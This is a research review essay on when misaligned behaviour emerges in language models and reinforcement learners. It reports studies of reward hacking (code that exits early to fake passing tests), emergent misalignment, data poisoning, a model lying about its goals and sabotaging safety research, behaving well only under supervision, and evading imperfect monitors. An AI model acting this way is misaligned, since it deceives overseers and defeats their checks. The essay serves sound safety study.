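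Claude most often risked distorting someone's beliefs through flattering agreement, and rarely through outright fabrication. Typically the user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer. Such agreement can be a false statement even though the idea was the user's, for example if Claude tells someone who wrongly believes that relatives are spying on them that they are right. But advising someone to leave a partner, or writing the message that ends the relationship, can make the decision for them without asserting anything false.

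Users seemed to like these conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received thumbs up more often than average, for all three kinds of harm. These ratings are relevant to Williams and colleagues' experiments, which had to assume that some users would reward a chatbot for indulging them. A company that trained on these ratings without other safeguards could strengthen the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential for harm.

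The ratings do not show that the behaviour caused the approval. People choose whether to give feedback, and some may sincerely want to hand over a decision. The severity ratings are also approximate. Claude's classifications were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error could still confuse a moderate case with a severe one. Because Claude is a strong model, these conversations provide little evidence of what a weak system would do.

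### How much falsehood and covertness contribute

Costello and colleagues provide the best available estimate of how much of a model's persuasive effect depends on falsehood. When their model did argue for a conspiracy theory, telling it to be accurate removed about 40 per cent of its effect. Most of those theories were false, so accuracy was probably a greater handicap than it would be on an ordinary political or financial question. In DeepMind's policy and finance experiments, a model told not to deceive did almost as well as one told to manipulate. Falsehood therefore seems to account for less than half of the effect in these experiments, and perhaps for very little when good true arguments support the model's side.

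No comparable figure exists for the effect of covertness. To measure it, researchers would have to hold the same conversation with two groups and tell only one of them what the chatbot was trying to do. The existing evidence suggests that covertness does little to make an argument more persuasive once someone is engaged in a discussion. It may mainly help reach people who would not have chosen to have that discussion, but Velez and colleagues found that keeping the persuasion hidden left the chatbot few chances to attempt it.

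The recommender in a newsfeed or video app chooses every item, so it can repeat a theme each day without seeming to change the subject, whereas a chatbot has to wait for a user to mention money or work before it can bring up basic income. The small effect of eight weeks of hidden remarks is therefore weak evidence that a recommender's influence would also be small.

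## When misaligned behaviour appears during training

Armstrong and Trazzi's argument implies that a system rewarded for people's reactions will begin to manipulate them early in training and gradually get better at it. Williams and colleagues' chatbot fits the first part, since its harmful replies became common within a few rounds. Most of the detailed evidence on timing concerns other misbehaviour in language models, such as cheating on programming tests and lying under pressure. In many of these experiments the researchers set out to produce the behaviour, so the results are better evidence that training can produce it than that it usually does.

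### How researchers date a behaviour

Training may reward a behaviour at one point, make it common much later, and spread it to unrelated tasks later still or not at all. Suppose a model that is learning to program happens to write code that exits before the tests run but makes them report success, and so earns a high score. Thousands of attempts later, the model does this half the time. Later still, it begins to lie about its work in ordinary conversation, which its training did not cover. Each of these events is an onset, so a claim that misbehaviour appears "early" could refer to any of them.

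Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. To find out when a behaviour became common, researchers give each checkpoint the same tasks and count how often the behaviour occurs. If a model cheats in 2 per cent of attempts at one checkpoint and 30 per cent at the next, cheating became common between the two. Small samples can make a behaviour seem to start later than it did. A behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of replies will be missing from more than a third of samples of 100 replies, but from only about one in twenty samples of 300.

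Checkpoints are less useful for finding when misbehaviour was first rewarded, because a single rewarded attempt barely changes the model. For that, researchers need a record of the model's attempts during training and the score each one received. To find when the misbehaviour spread to other tasks, they need tests that differ from the training tasks. They also need a comparison model with the same training but no opportunity to misbehave, because ordinary training can change a model's answers too.

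### From the first reward to a common behaviour

A behaviour can stay rare long after it is first rewarded. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses ideas from population genetics to predict how a behaviour's frequency changes. Its formula applies to GRPO, the method Eshuijs and colleagues used, which compares a group of replies to the same message. A reply's advantage is how far its reward is above or below the group's average, on a standardised scale.

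Let p be the fraction of replies that show the behaviour, and A their average advantage. In each batch of training, the behaviour's weight, measured on a logarithmic scale, changes by

Δθ = κη · p · A

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Now suppose that replies with the behaviour have an average advantage g higher than replies without it. Advantages average to zero, so replies with the behaviour have an average of (1 − p)g and the others an average of −pg. Training therefore raises the weight of the behaviour by κηg·p(1 − p) and lowers the weight of its absence by the same amount. If L is the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), its rate of change per batch is

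dL/dt ≈ 2κηg · p(1 − p)

Training can reinforce a behaviour only when the model produces it, so the right-hand side is small when p is small and zero when p is zero. In an invented example where 2κηg is 0.1, a behaviour that starts in 1 per cent of replies takes about 950 batches to reach 10 per cent, and only about 130 more to reach 50 per cent. A behaviour that starts in 0.1 per cent of replies takes about 10,100 batches to reach 50 per cent.

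Tests of the checkpoints in this example would show very little of the behaviour for most of the run and then a rapid rise, even though the reward favoured the behaviour equally throughout. A sudden onset is therefore not evidence that a model has made a decision or begun to carry out a plan. Armstrong and Trazzi's gradual process could also look abrupt in such tests.

*Beam Model Technical Report* compares predictions of this kind with 318 training runs. A model's behaviour after supervised fine-tuning, when it learns from example answers before reinforcement learning, was already useful for predicting its later behaviour. But reinforcement learning could greatly change how often a behaviour occurred, and predictions improved when they also accounted for how much the reward favoured that behaviour.

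The formula would fit Williams and colleagues' experiments less well, because their method, KTO, gives rare replies more influence. That extra influence may partly explain why their chatbot changed so quickly.

### When narrow training has broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave a language model a small amount of extra training on code with security flaws. Afterwards, the model also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It deceived people, gave malicious advice and, in one example, praised the Nazis. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, so the only unexpected result was that the bad behaviour spread to other subjects.

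Owain Evans, who worked on the study, gave his leading explanation in an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Qureshi, 2026). He thinks a chatbot plays a character, the helpful assistant, and the extra training changes what that character is like. An assistant who is malicious only when writing Python code, and otherwise kind and honest, would be a very strange character that probably doesn't appear in the model's training text. Generally malicious characters are more common there. Evans does not consider this a full explanation, because neural networks can also learn very specific habits. But when OpenAI repeated the experiment, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

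If Evans is right, this kind of spread requires a model that has learned from text how malicious people behave. A video app has not learned this, so learning to use cliffhangers would not make it deceptive. But the language model may not need to be very capable. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion parameters. They reported that what the models had learned internally and how they behaved both changed suddenly during training.

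Evans described to Qureshi another experiment, in which his team trained a model on 90 harmless answers about topics such as favourite soup and music. Together, the answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, but a filter that checked each one separately would not have removed any of them. The model began to identify as Hitler and expressed his political views, although the researchers had carefully kept politics out of the data.

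Tests can also miss broad misbehaviour. Evans's team trained a model mostly on normal recipes, but the recipes with fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave sensible advice on how to make money quickly, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A researcher who tested every checkpoint without mentioning the sea would have concluded that the misbehaviour never spread. Williams and colleagues' chatbot similarly did well on standard tests that included no gameable users.

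### How much bad data it takes

Real training data may contain a few bad examples by accident. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed wrong medical advice into a general collection of instructions and answers, then trained two small models on the mixture. They measured deception with a benchmark that checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its reasoning and the belief it expresses when asked neutrally. For example, a model might identify an advertisement as misleading in its reasoning and then recommend running it.

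The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers. A dash means that Hu and colleagues give no figure for that mixture in their main results.

| Bad data, relative to ordinary data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 26.94 | 21.67 |
| None | 25.70 | 18.89 |
| 2% | – | 22.78 |
| 5% | 21.11 | 25.00 |
| 10% | 25.99 | 26.11 |
| 20% | 23.46 | 26.26 |
| 30% | 30.56 | – |
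| 50% | 26.70 | – |

Hu and colleagues' figures do not support the precise thresholds they give for a clear increase in deception, which are 2 per cent bad data for Qwen and about 30 per cent for Llama. The reported deception rates correspond to a test of about 180 questions, so Qwen's increase at 2 per cent is a change from 34 deceptive answers to 41, which could easily be chance. Qwen's rate at 2 per cent is also only about one percentage point above its rate before any extra training. Llama's rate falls again at 50 per cent, which is hard to explain if 30 per cent is a real threshold. Qwen's consistently higher rates at 5, 10 and 20 per cent are better evidence that it is more sensitive to bad data than Llama.

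The amount also depends on the test. On a second benchmark, which compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers when asked neutrally, 1 per cent bad data lowered honesty scores relative to the original models by 25 per cent for Qwen and 8 per cent for Llama. Neither model became generally less capable after training on mixtures with 5 to 20 per cent bad data, so a developer who checked only mathematics, programming and general knowledge would have missed the change.

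Hu and colleagues also tested whether user approval could have a similar effect. They used GPT-4o-mini to simulate people seeking help from a therapist, some of whom wanted support for harmful behaviour such as a return to drinking. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the conversations that these simulated users rated most highly. Its deception rate on the first benchmark was 27.93 per cent when no users wanted support for harmful behaviour, 30.51 per cent when a tenth did, 33.52 per cent when half did, and 36.52 per cent when all did.

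The rate did not rise steadily, and was only 28.84 per cent when a fifth of users wanted harmful support. But the overall trend suggests that training on approval can make a model more dishonest in situations unlike those in training. Such dishonesty goes further than the manipulation that earned the approval, because a model can encourage someone to drink without lying.

### Whether larger models are more susceptible

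Evans told Qureshi that researchers do not have a good understanding of how emergent misalignment changes with model size. Misalignment is hard to compare across models because much of it consists of attitudes and intentions, not a single act that researchers can count. He said that larger models do not seem to avoid the problem, and that they are better at sneaky or deceptive behaviour when they become misaligned.

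A model could therefore become more dangerous with size without becoming more likely to change. Turner and colleagues showed that small models can change too. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are almost the same size but responded differently to the same kind of bad data, so earlier training or design probably matters as well. Similarly, in Eshuijs and colleagues' experiments on user approval, larger models exploited users more in some settings and less in others.

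### When cheating on tests leads to other misbehaviour

In the experiments on bad data, researchers gave the model examples to copy, but a model can also discover bad behaviour through reinforcement learning. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested this with four games designed to allow reward hacking. Their loopholes included a proxy measure that could rise without better work and a chance for the model to influence its own evaluation. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes although nobody had told them to.

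Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used a more realistic setting in 2025. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its instructions or through invented documents, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. The model could cheat by ending a program early with a signal that the tests counted as success, or by returning an object that counted as equal to any answer.

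In this experiment, the model learned to cheat and then behaved badly on tests unrelated to programming. Its misalignment scores rose sharply at about the time cheating became common, so as far as the checkpoints could show, the bad behaviour spread to other tasks almost immediately.

The broader behaviour included deliberate deception. When a user asked about its goals, the model sometimes reasoned that it really wanted as much reward as possible but that people would not like this, then said it wanted to be helpful. In Anthropic's coding assistant, it tried to sabotage safety research. These behaviours required a model that could predict how people would respond to an honest answer and could program well, so they are not evidence that a weak system would do the same.

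The programming tasks came from real training, but the researchers deliberately gave the model knowledge of how to cheat. They did not train it to lie about its goals or sabotage research.

In March 2026 a team at the UK AI Security Institute published an attempt to reproduce the result with open models. The team trained two Olmo 3 models (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion) on programming tasks with three deliberate loopholes. When the instructions described the loopholes but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most versions of the training. When the models knew about the loopholes only from invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and both GPT-OSS models did not.

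Cheating did not reliably lead to much other misbehaviour. When the instructions described the loopholes, the four most misaligned runs had average rates of between 4.0 and 6.4 per cent across the misalignment tests. The Olmo runs that relied on documents had average rates of between 5.7 and 12.8 per cent. In those runs, the smaller Olmo model had the higher rates, which is another reason to doubt a simple relationship with model size.

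Most of the increase in the document runs came from one test, which measures whether a model will frame a colleague. One run of the smaller Olmo model framed the colleague 65 per cent of the time but scored no higher than 5.5 per cent on the three other tests reported alongside that one. This failure is serious but narrower than the word "broad" suggests. A follow-up examined the wording of the instructions, but rates were so low and error bars so wide that the team felt it could not conclude much.

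The team also found that the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models became more misaligned after training on the documents, before reinforcement learning had rewarded them for cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such increase. The smaller Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned in a comparison run with the loopholes closed, so cheating may not explain all of the 12.8 per cent.

In some runs, the model learned to cheat, its reward collapsed almost to zero, and it then learned to cheat again more firmly, so there was no single onset. The team tested misalignment at every checkpoint in only one run. In the others, it tested a checkpoint chosen just after cheating peaked, which can show how far misbehaviour had spread by then but not when it began.

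Part of the difference from Anthropic's results may come from how the two teams counted misaligned behaviour. The original tests sometimes classified gibberish or a misunderstanding as misaligned, so the institute's team used a stricter judge that required clear signs of bad intent. The institute's experiments still support the idea that reward hacking can spread to other tasks, but not that it usually does.

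### Reward-seeking in one training run

A model that cheats on tests may have learned only a few tricks, or it may have learned to work out what the grader (whatever process scores its answers) rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. It defines a reward-seeker as a model that has some representation of the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

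Reward hacking does not need that ability. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object earned its reward without any concept of a judge. A weak system can therefore hack its reward long before it could become a reward-seeker, if it ever could.

Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and a helpful model act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing a model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and the developer's leadership preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents had to describe a conflict because a helpful model trained only on the grader's preference could reasonably infer that users shared it.

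For some choice f, let R₁ be how often the model chooses f when it believes that the grader wants f and the leadership wants the opposite. Let R₂ be how often it chooses f when the preferences are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

Δ = log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues used log odds because a difference in percentages cannot grow much when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%.

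They applied this method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either break the promise or fail to complete the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believed that the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed that the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
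|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time even before it learned from the documents. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to have depended on the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. A similar pattern appeared in a task where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying official reports.

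They also measured harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 kinds of programming task. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, the company's leadership and a fictional European law. Behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear in two of the four main kinds of task, and the evidence was mixed in the other two.

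Højmark and colleagues found no other explanation that adequately accounted for the increase. Among those they examined were that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better or recalled them more often during longer reasoning. They had also tested the method on models trained to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but it did less well with a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four kinds of task.

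Models trained to hack their rewards were also more sensitive to the grader. For one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a GPT-OSS model and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Reward hacking and reward-seeking can evidently increase together, but by amounts that vary widely between models.

The o3 result is closer to ordinary training than most of the evidence on emergent misalignment, because OpenAI ran the reinforcement learning to improve the model, not to make it misbehave. The researchers added the conflicting beliefs afterwards to measure what the run had produced. But all four checkpoints come from one run, and both early and late checkpoints sometimes searched for the program that graded them. The experiment therefore shows that reward-seeking increased, but not when it began.

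In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the forum user vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this comparison to show why, but the result is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

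One possible reason for the difference is how varied the training was. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to work out when reinforcement learning favours reward-seeking over behaviour that earns a high reward without any reasoning about reward. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick may work in only one environment, but Højmark and colleagues point out that tracking the grader's preferences can earn a high score in many.

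The growth formula in *Beam Model Technical Report* is separate from this reasoning but can illustrate it. Suppose a model starts out using a trick in 1 per cent of its attempts in the only environment where the trick works. In 0.1 per cent of its attempts across all environments, it tries to work out what the grader will reward. Both strategies have the same reward advantage, 2κηg is again 0.1, and the developers can run up to 12,000 batches.

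If all training takes place in one environment, the model uses the trick in half of all attempts after about 1,080 batches, long before the general strategy could become that common. If the developers divide the training equally among 20 environments, each with a different trick, every trick gets only 600 batches and grows from 1 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. The general strategy earns reward in all 12,000 batches and passes 50 per cent after about 10,100. This calculation ignores competition between the strategies and assumes that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over completely to the others.

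In this example, a general strategy that starts out ten times rarer needs roughly ten times as many environments, and roughly ten times as much total training, to overtake the tricks. Similarly, in the model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very unlikely at the start, as long as training is varied enough. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between reward-seeking dominating and not dominating is approximately a straight line.

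Such models leave out much of what happens in real training, and neither the o3 run nor the Olmo comparison varied the number of environments while keeping everything else the same. Better measurements of real training could help test the hypothesis. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can act on the cause of a misaligned trait.

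Developers often add new kinds of training task to stop a model from relying on a narrow trick. If varied training does favour reward-seeking, this may remove the tricks but leave the reward-seeking in place, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what each new grader will reward will also score well on the new tasks.

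## How dishonesty changes with capability, and whether it gives early warning

If the sordid stumble view is right, developers will get a warning before an AI with bad aims becomes dangerous. That warning is useful only if three predictions hold: systems with bad aims misbehave openly before they can hide those aims well, people notice and recognise the misbehaviour, and developers then repair the system rather than just remove the signs. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy defined the stumble only by the order of events, but the "plenty of time" they expected for containment depends on all three.

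### Simulated treacherous turns

Before their joint essay, Armstrong and Trazzi each designed a miniature treacherous turn. Armstrong's version, *A toy model of the treacherous turn* (2016), borrows its characters from a Legend of Zelda video game. An agent called Link brings crystals to a shopkeeper, who pays him in hearts made by a machine. Link could get more hearts by using the machine himself, so the shopkeeper keeps it behind ice and has a button that kills Link. But Link needs a bow to break the ice around some crystals, and he can also use the bow to kill the shopkeeper.

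Armstrong reasoned about this world without running it, and Trazzi turned it into a program in *A gym gridworld environment for the treacherous turn* (2018). Each episode lasts 200 moves. For the first 100, Link's bow kills the shopkeeper half the time, and he loses 10 points for a failed shot. For the last 100, his bow never fails. Link gains 1 point for a heart, loses 100 for trying to use the machine while the shopkeeper is alive, and loses 0.1 for most other moves.

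With the first bow, a shot at the shopkeeper loses about 5 points on average, and its only possible benefit is that Link gets a 1-point heart a little sooner. With the second bow, it loses 0.1 points. After 2,000 episodes, a Q-learner delivered crystals while it had the first bow and killed the shopkeeper every time once it had the second.

Link hid nothing, as Trazzi acknowledged. It had no model of the shopkeeper and had only learned which moves earned reward with each bow. It also misbehaved openly during training, because a Q-learner can learn the penalty for a failed shot only by failing. One commenter therefore said that the simulation showed Goertzel's prediction rather than a treacherous turn. In another comment, someone suggested treating the first 1,999 episodes as happening in Link's mind and only the last as real.

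Some algorithms do rehearse in this way. *AI Risk Demos*, by the writer Gwern, discusses an earlier puzzle of Armstrong's in which a robot is rewarded for pushing blocks into a hole. A camera ends the run once one block is in. The robot can earn more by first placing a block in front of the camera, then pushing in several others. A deep Q-network, which learns only from moves it has made, took about 100,000 trials to learn this.

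A planning algorithm instead searches through sequences of moves in a model of the world before it acts, so it could block the camera on its first real attempt. Gwern suggests that such a planner might usually choose a good plan after 1,000 rounds of search and a bad one after 10,000. People watching only its behaviour would see no sign of the change beforehand.

The stumble's predicted order therefore seems right for systems that learn by trial and error, as many weak systems do, but not for systems that plan. Even with trial and error, early misbehaviour gives warning only if people recognise it. An arrow fired at a shopkeeper is easy to recognise as misbehaviour, but one very biased story among twenty ordinary ones might look like an editor's poor choice.

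Deep learning has not reproduced Trazzi's result. Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (*Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) found that Trazzi's learner had memorised one exact sequence of moves and failed badly if it started from a different square. They varied the positions, changed the rewards so that killing the shopkeeper scored higher once Link had the better bow, and trained neural networks in the new world. The networks never made the treacherous turn, because they stopped exploring once they had learned to deliver crystals and so missed the higher-scoring option.

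The researchers could produce the behaviour only by training for it directly. In four copies of the world, Link earned rewards for deliveries and never got the better bow. In four others, Link got that bow immediately and earned rewards only for killing the shopkeeper and taking over the machine. The researchers then tested Link in episodes where it got the bow partway through, which had not happened in training. In 75 to 88 per cent of these episodes, depending on the version, Link behaved well before getting the bow and attacked afterwards.

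Ashcraft and colleagues also used a simpler world called the Absent Supervisor. The shortest path to the goal crosses a square that the learner loses points for touching, but only if a supervisor is present, and the learner can see whether one is. The supervisor was present in half of the training episodes. The learner then took the long path when the supervisor was there and the shortcut otherwise, with 100 per cent accuracy.

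They classify this as planted behaviour rather than a true treacherous turn, because the training mixed punished and unpunished cases. But a company could create such a mixture by accident, for example by reviewing only some of a system's work. The learner only had to detect a feature that came with punishment, not understand what a supervisor was, so even a weak system can behave well under supervision and badly without it.

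### Inconsistent answers from stronger and weaker models

With language models, researchers can test the stumble another way, by comparing models of different abilities. If bad aims show first as clumsy lies, weaker models should be easier to catch lying. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for lies that nobody had asked for by giving 16 models logic puzzles about invented people. Each puzzle lists who can contact whom, and the model has to say whether one person can reach another through the others. In some puzzles the chain of contacts is complete; in others one link is missing, so the correct answer is no. A puzzle's size is the number of people in it, from 3 to 80.

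After giving a model a puzzle with a missing link, the researchers asked it about a shorter part of the same chain that included the gap. They treated its answer to the short question as its belief and its answer to the long one as what it chose to express. Their deceptive behaviour score is the probability that a model gets the long question wrong and the short one right.

A second measure, the deceptive intention score, compares accuracy on complete and broken chains:

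ρ = ½ × [log(C / B) + log(C′ / B′)]

C and B are the model's accuracy on complete and broken chains. C′ and B′ are the same accuracies when the question is whether one person *cannot* contact the other. A bias towards answering yes has opposite effects on the two versions of the question, so it cancels out. A positive score means that the model tends to treat broken chains as complete, and a negative score means that it tends to treat complete chains as broken.

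Both scores were low for small questions and rose as the questions got larger. Inconsistent answers began at size 5 for phi-4, a weaker model, and at size 20 for stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. On very large questions, the weaker models' scores fell again because they started to guess. Newer models had lower scores overall, with exceptions such as the rise in the intention score from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1.

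Wu and colleagues accept that neither score can establish deception by itself. A model might get a long question wrong because the question is too hard, and a consistent preference for one answer might be an honest mistake. They argue that high scores on both are strong evidence of deception. They also found that the two scores tended to rise together.

To see why that isn't enough, suppose a model can follow a chain of 10 people but not one of 20. On longer chains it concludes that a connection exists 90 per cent of the time, perhaps because both names appear in the list and most of the links are there. It is then right on 90 per cent of complete chains and 10 per cent of broken ones, for both versions of the question, so ρ is log 9, or about 2.2. If the follow-up question covers only 10 people, the model answers it correctly, and its behaviour score is 0.9. Both scores are high even though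 the model used a poor shortcut rather than lying.

This explanation also fits the results for weaker and stronger models. A model would start to rely on a shortcut when the chain became too long for it to follow, and a weaker model would reach that point with a shorter chain.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues supports this reading. They told two models that the user had a strong intuition that a connection existed. The models invented links more often, but their behaviour scores hardly changed. Wu and colleagues conclude that inconsistency depends mainly on the size of the question, as one would expect if it came from difficulty rather than a wish to mislead.

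Shkolnikov (2026) adds two objections in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. The model's answer to the short question shows what it favours after reading that question, but the model may not have believed the same thing earlier. The experiment also doesn't show that the model gains anything by misleading the user. The experiment is therefore better evidence of where reasoning breaks down than of when lying begins, and it gives the sordid stumble little support.

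The MASK benchmark, published by Richard Ren and colleagues in 2025, separates honesty from accuracy more clearly. It counts a model's answer under pressure as a lie only if it contradicts the view the model gives when asked neutrally, so honest mistakes do not count. Larger models were more accurate on this benchmark but not more honest. Greater capability may therefore reduce the errors that Wu and colleagues measured without making a model less likely to lie when a prompt gives it a reason.

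In 2024 Thilo Hagendorff reported that newer language models did much better than earlier ones on tasks about false beliefs and deception. In one type of task, a burglar wants to know where something valuable is, and the model has to choose what to tell him. The prompt states what each character knows and gives the model a goal it can reach only by misleading someone. As Shkolnikov points out, these tasks show that a model can work out a deceptive answer, but the aim comes from the prompt.

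### Where a deceptive aim comes from

The sordid stumble concerns systems that have bad aims of their own. A model that lies badly because it was prompted to lie reveals its level of skill but not its aims. To separate the two, Shkolnikov asks how much a misleading statement reveals about the process that produced it. He imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the program trades and denies it. This looks like deceit, but the denial came from a coin toss rather than an aim to mislead.

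A language model's answers also depend partly on chance. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and a separate step usually picks a word at random according to those probabilities. Shkolnikov showed two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a factual record and asked a yes-or-no question about it. In cases where the random step could produce the false answer, about one answer in five was false. Often the model had given the true answer the higher probability. Researchers who saw only the answers could mistake these false answers for a preference for lying.

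He then tested whether the models took account of what the listener knew. Each model played a trading system that had used an inside tip and had to answer its manager Amy's question about it. When Amy did not already know about the tip, the preference for concealment was higher than when she did, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. The effect depended heavily on the question's wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively phrased questions, but only 8 and 1 for negatively phrased ones.

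The two models' preferences changed depending on what another person could be made to believe. This is evidence that they have part of the competence needed to deceive, so neither is weak in that sense.

A further experiment tested where the strategy came from. One version of the prompt gave the model the goal of protecting its gains and said that admitting the tip would forfeit them. Another also told it to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. This instruction raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The increases were about 36 and 29 points when Shkolnikov let the models reason first but cut the reasoning off before they gave an answer. At least in these two models, a goal and a motive were therefore much less effective than a prompt that also supplied the lie.

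Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment establishes that a deceptive aim belongs to the model itself, because even if the prompt does not supply the strategy, the model may have learned it from its training text. This is a reasonable warning against reading too much into role-play, but the standard is too strict for judging risk. If an aim counts as a model's own only when neither the prompt nor training supplied it, no trained model could have one.

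For developers, the more useful distinction is between aims that come from a prompt and aims that come from training. They can remove a prompted aim by changing the prompt, but a model may carry a trained aim into every conversation. The growing reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' o3 checkpoints is closer to a trained aim, since reinforcement learning strengthened it and nobody asked for it in a prompt.

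This matters for the stumble because a model's abilities and aims can develop at different times. A model may become good at deception by training on novels, playing negotiation games and following instructions to write villains. If later training gives it a bad aim, it will already be skilled at lying. Goertzel's learner, by contrast, acquires its values while its general intelligence is still below human level.

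### Whether a simulated world would reveal manipulation

Misbehaviour gives a warning only if someone recognises it, and OpenAI's testers had just a vague sense that the GPT-4o update was slightly off. A model's written reasoning can make misbehaviour easier to recognise. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that GPT-4o was very effective at spotting reward hacking when given another model's reasoning, and much better than a monitor given only actions and outputs.

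But such monitoring depends on the model writing its reasoning openly, and developers may not know how well a model can control what it writes. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Cheng says that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for such control did not exist yet.

A reader of Armstrong and Trazzi's essay proposed a check that does not depend on written reasoning. Developers could put the system in a toy world where any manipulation of the simulated people would be detectable. The system would either manipulate the simulated people and get caught, or hold back to win the developers' trust. Holding back would be the pretence Bostrom described, so the reader thought manipulation could not go undetected in careful testing without a treacherous turn.

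The check could work on a newsfeed that cannot recognise a test. If it has learned to place one blatantly biased story among twenty ordinary ones, it will probably do the same for simulated readers. The developers could then compare those readers' beliefs before and after reading the feed.

However, the test works only if the simulated readers share the weaknesses of real ones. If the developers did not think of the contrast effect, the blatant story will not change the simulated readers' labels and may look like a harmless mistake. The model of users that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues learned from data made a manipulative recommender look much safer than it was. A newsfeed with billions of users may also learn the trick only after release, so developers would need to repeat the test as the system keeps training.

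A weak system may also behave differently in the toy world without recognising it as a test, as the Absent Supervisor learner did. Suppose developers train the newsfeed partly on simulated readers and penalise it for manipulating them. If the simulated readers never open the app at night, training may produce a newsfeed that manipulates people only at night. Williams and colleagues' experiment with red-loving users shows that a system can learn to manipulate selectively based on an irrelevant feature.

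Good behaviour in the toy world is much harder to interpret when a system can recognise a test, because the system may behave well only because it has noticed the test. Recent frontier models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Such a remark makes good behaviour weaker evidence, although it does not prove that the model would otherwise have behaved worse. Bad behaviour is still informative, since it shows that the system manipulated people whether or not it noticed the test.

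### What happens after the alarm

Even a warning that people notice can do harm if developers respond to it badly. In a footnote, Armstrong and Trazzi say it would be disastrous to restart and adjust an AI after each alarm until the alarm stopped. Developers would then keep whichever version did not set off the alarm, whether it was safe or misbehaved in a way the alarm missed.

Armstrong had worked out this process in his 2016 toy model. He supposed that Link could collect crystals faster by being rude to other agents, and that the shopkeeper shut down any version of Link that seemed rude. Polite versions collect crystals more slowly, so the most successful surviving versions are rude in ways the shopkeeper can't detect, even if Link had no desire to deceive at the start. Continued selection improves the concealment, which can eventually hide more dangerous aims as well.

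The argument depends on random changes producing versions whose rudeness is harder to detect. Armstrong made this more likely by imagining a form of evolution that is much better than real evolution at finding new solutions.

A similar argument applies to penalties during training. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Kevin Baum (2026) considers an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects that it broke a safety rule. In an invented example, an agent earns 10 points by breaking a rule or 6 by obeying it, and loses 10 points if the monitor detects a violation. The agent earns more on average by breaking the rule if the monitor detects fewer than 40 per cent of violations.

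Suppose the developers improve the monitor until it detects 60 per cent of ordinary violations. These now earn an average of 4 points, so obeying is better. But a subtler violation that the monitor detects only 10 per cent of the time earns an average of 9. Training will favour obedience unless the agent tries the subtler violation. Kevin Baum argues that more training can therefore make an agent less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. He also doubts that separate safety training will solve this, because an agent that can tell such training apart from ordinary tasks may learn to obey the rules only during that training.

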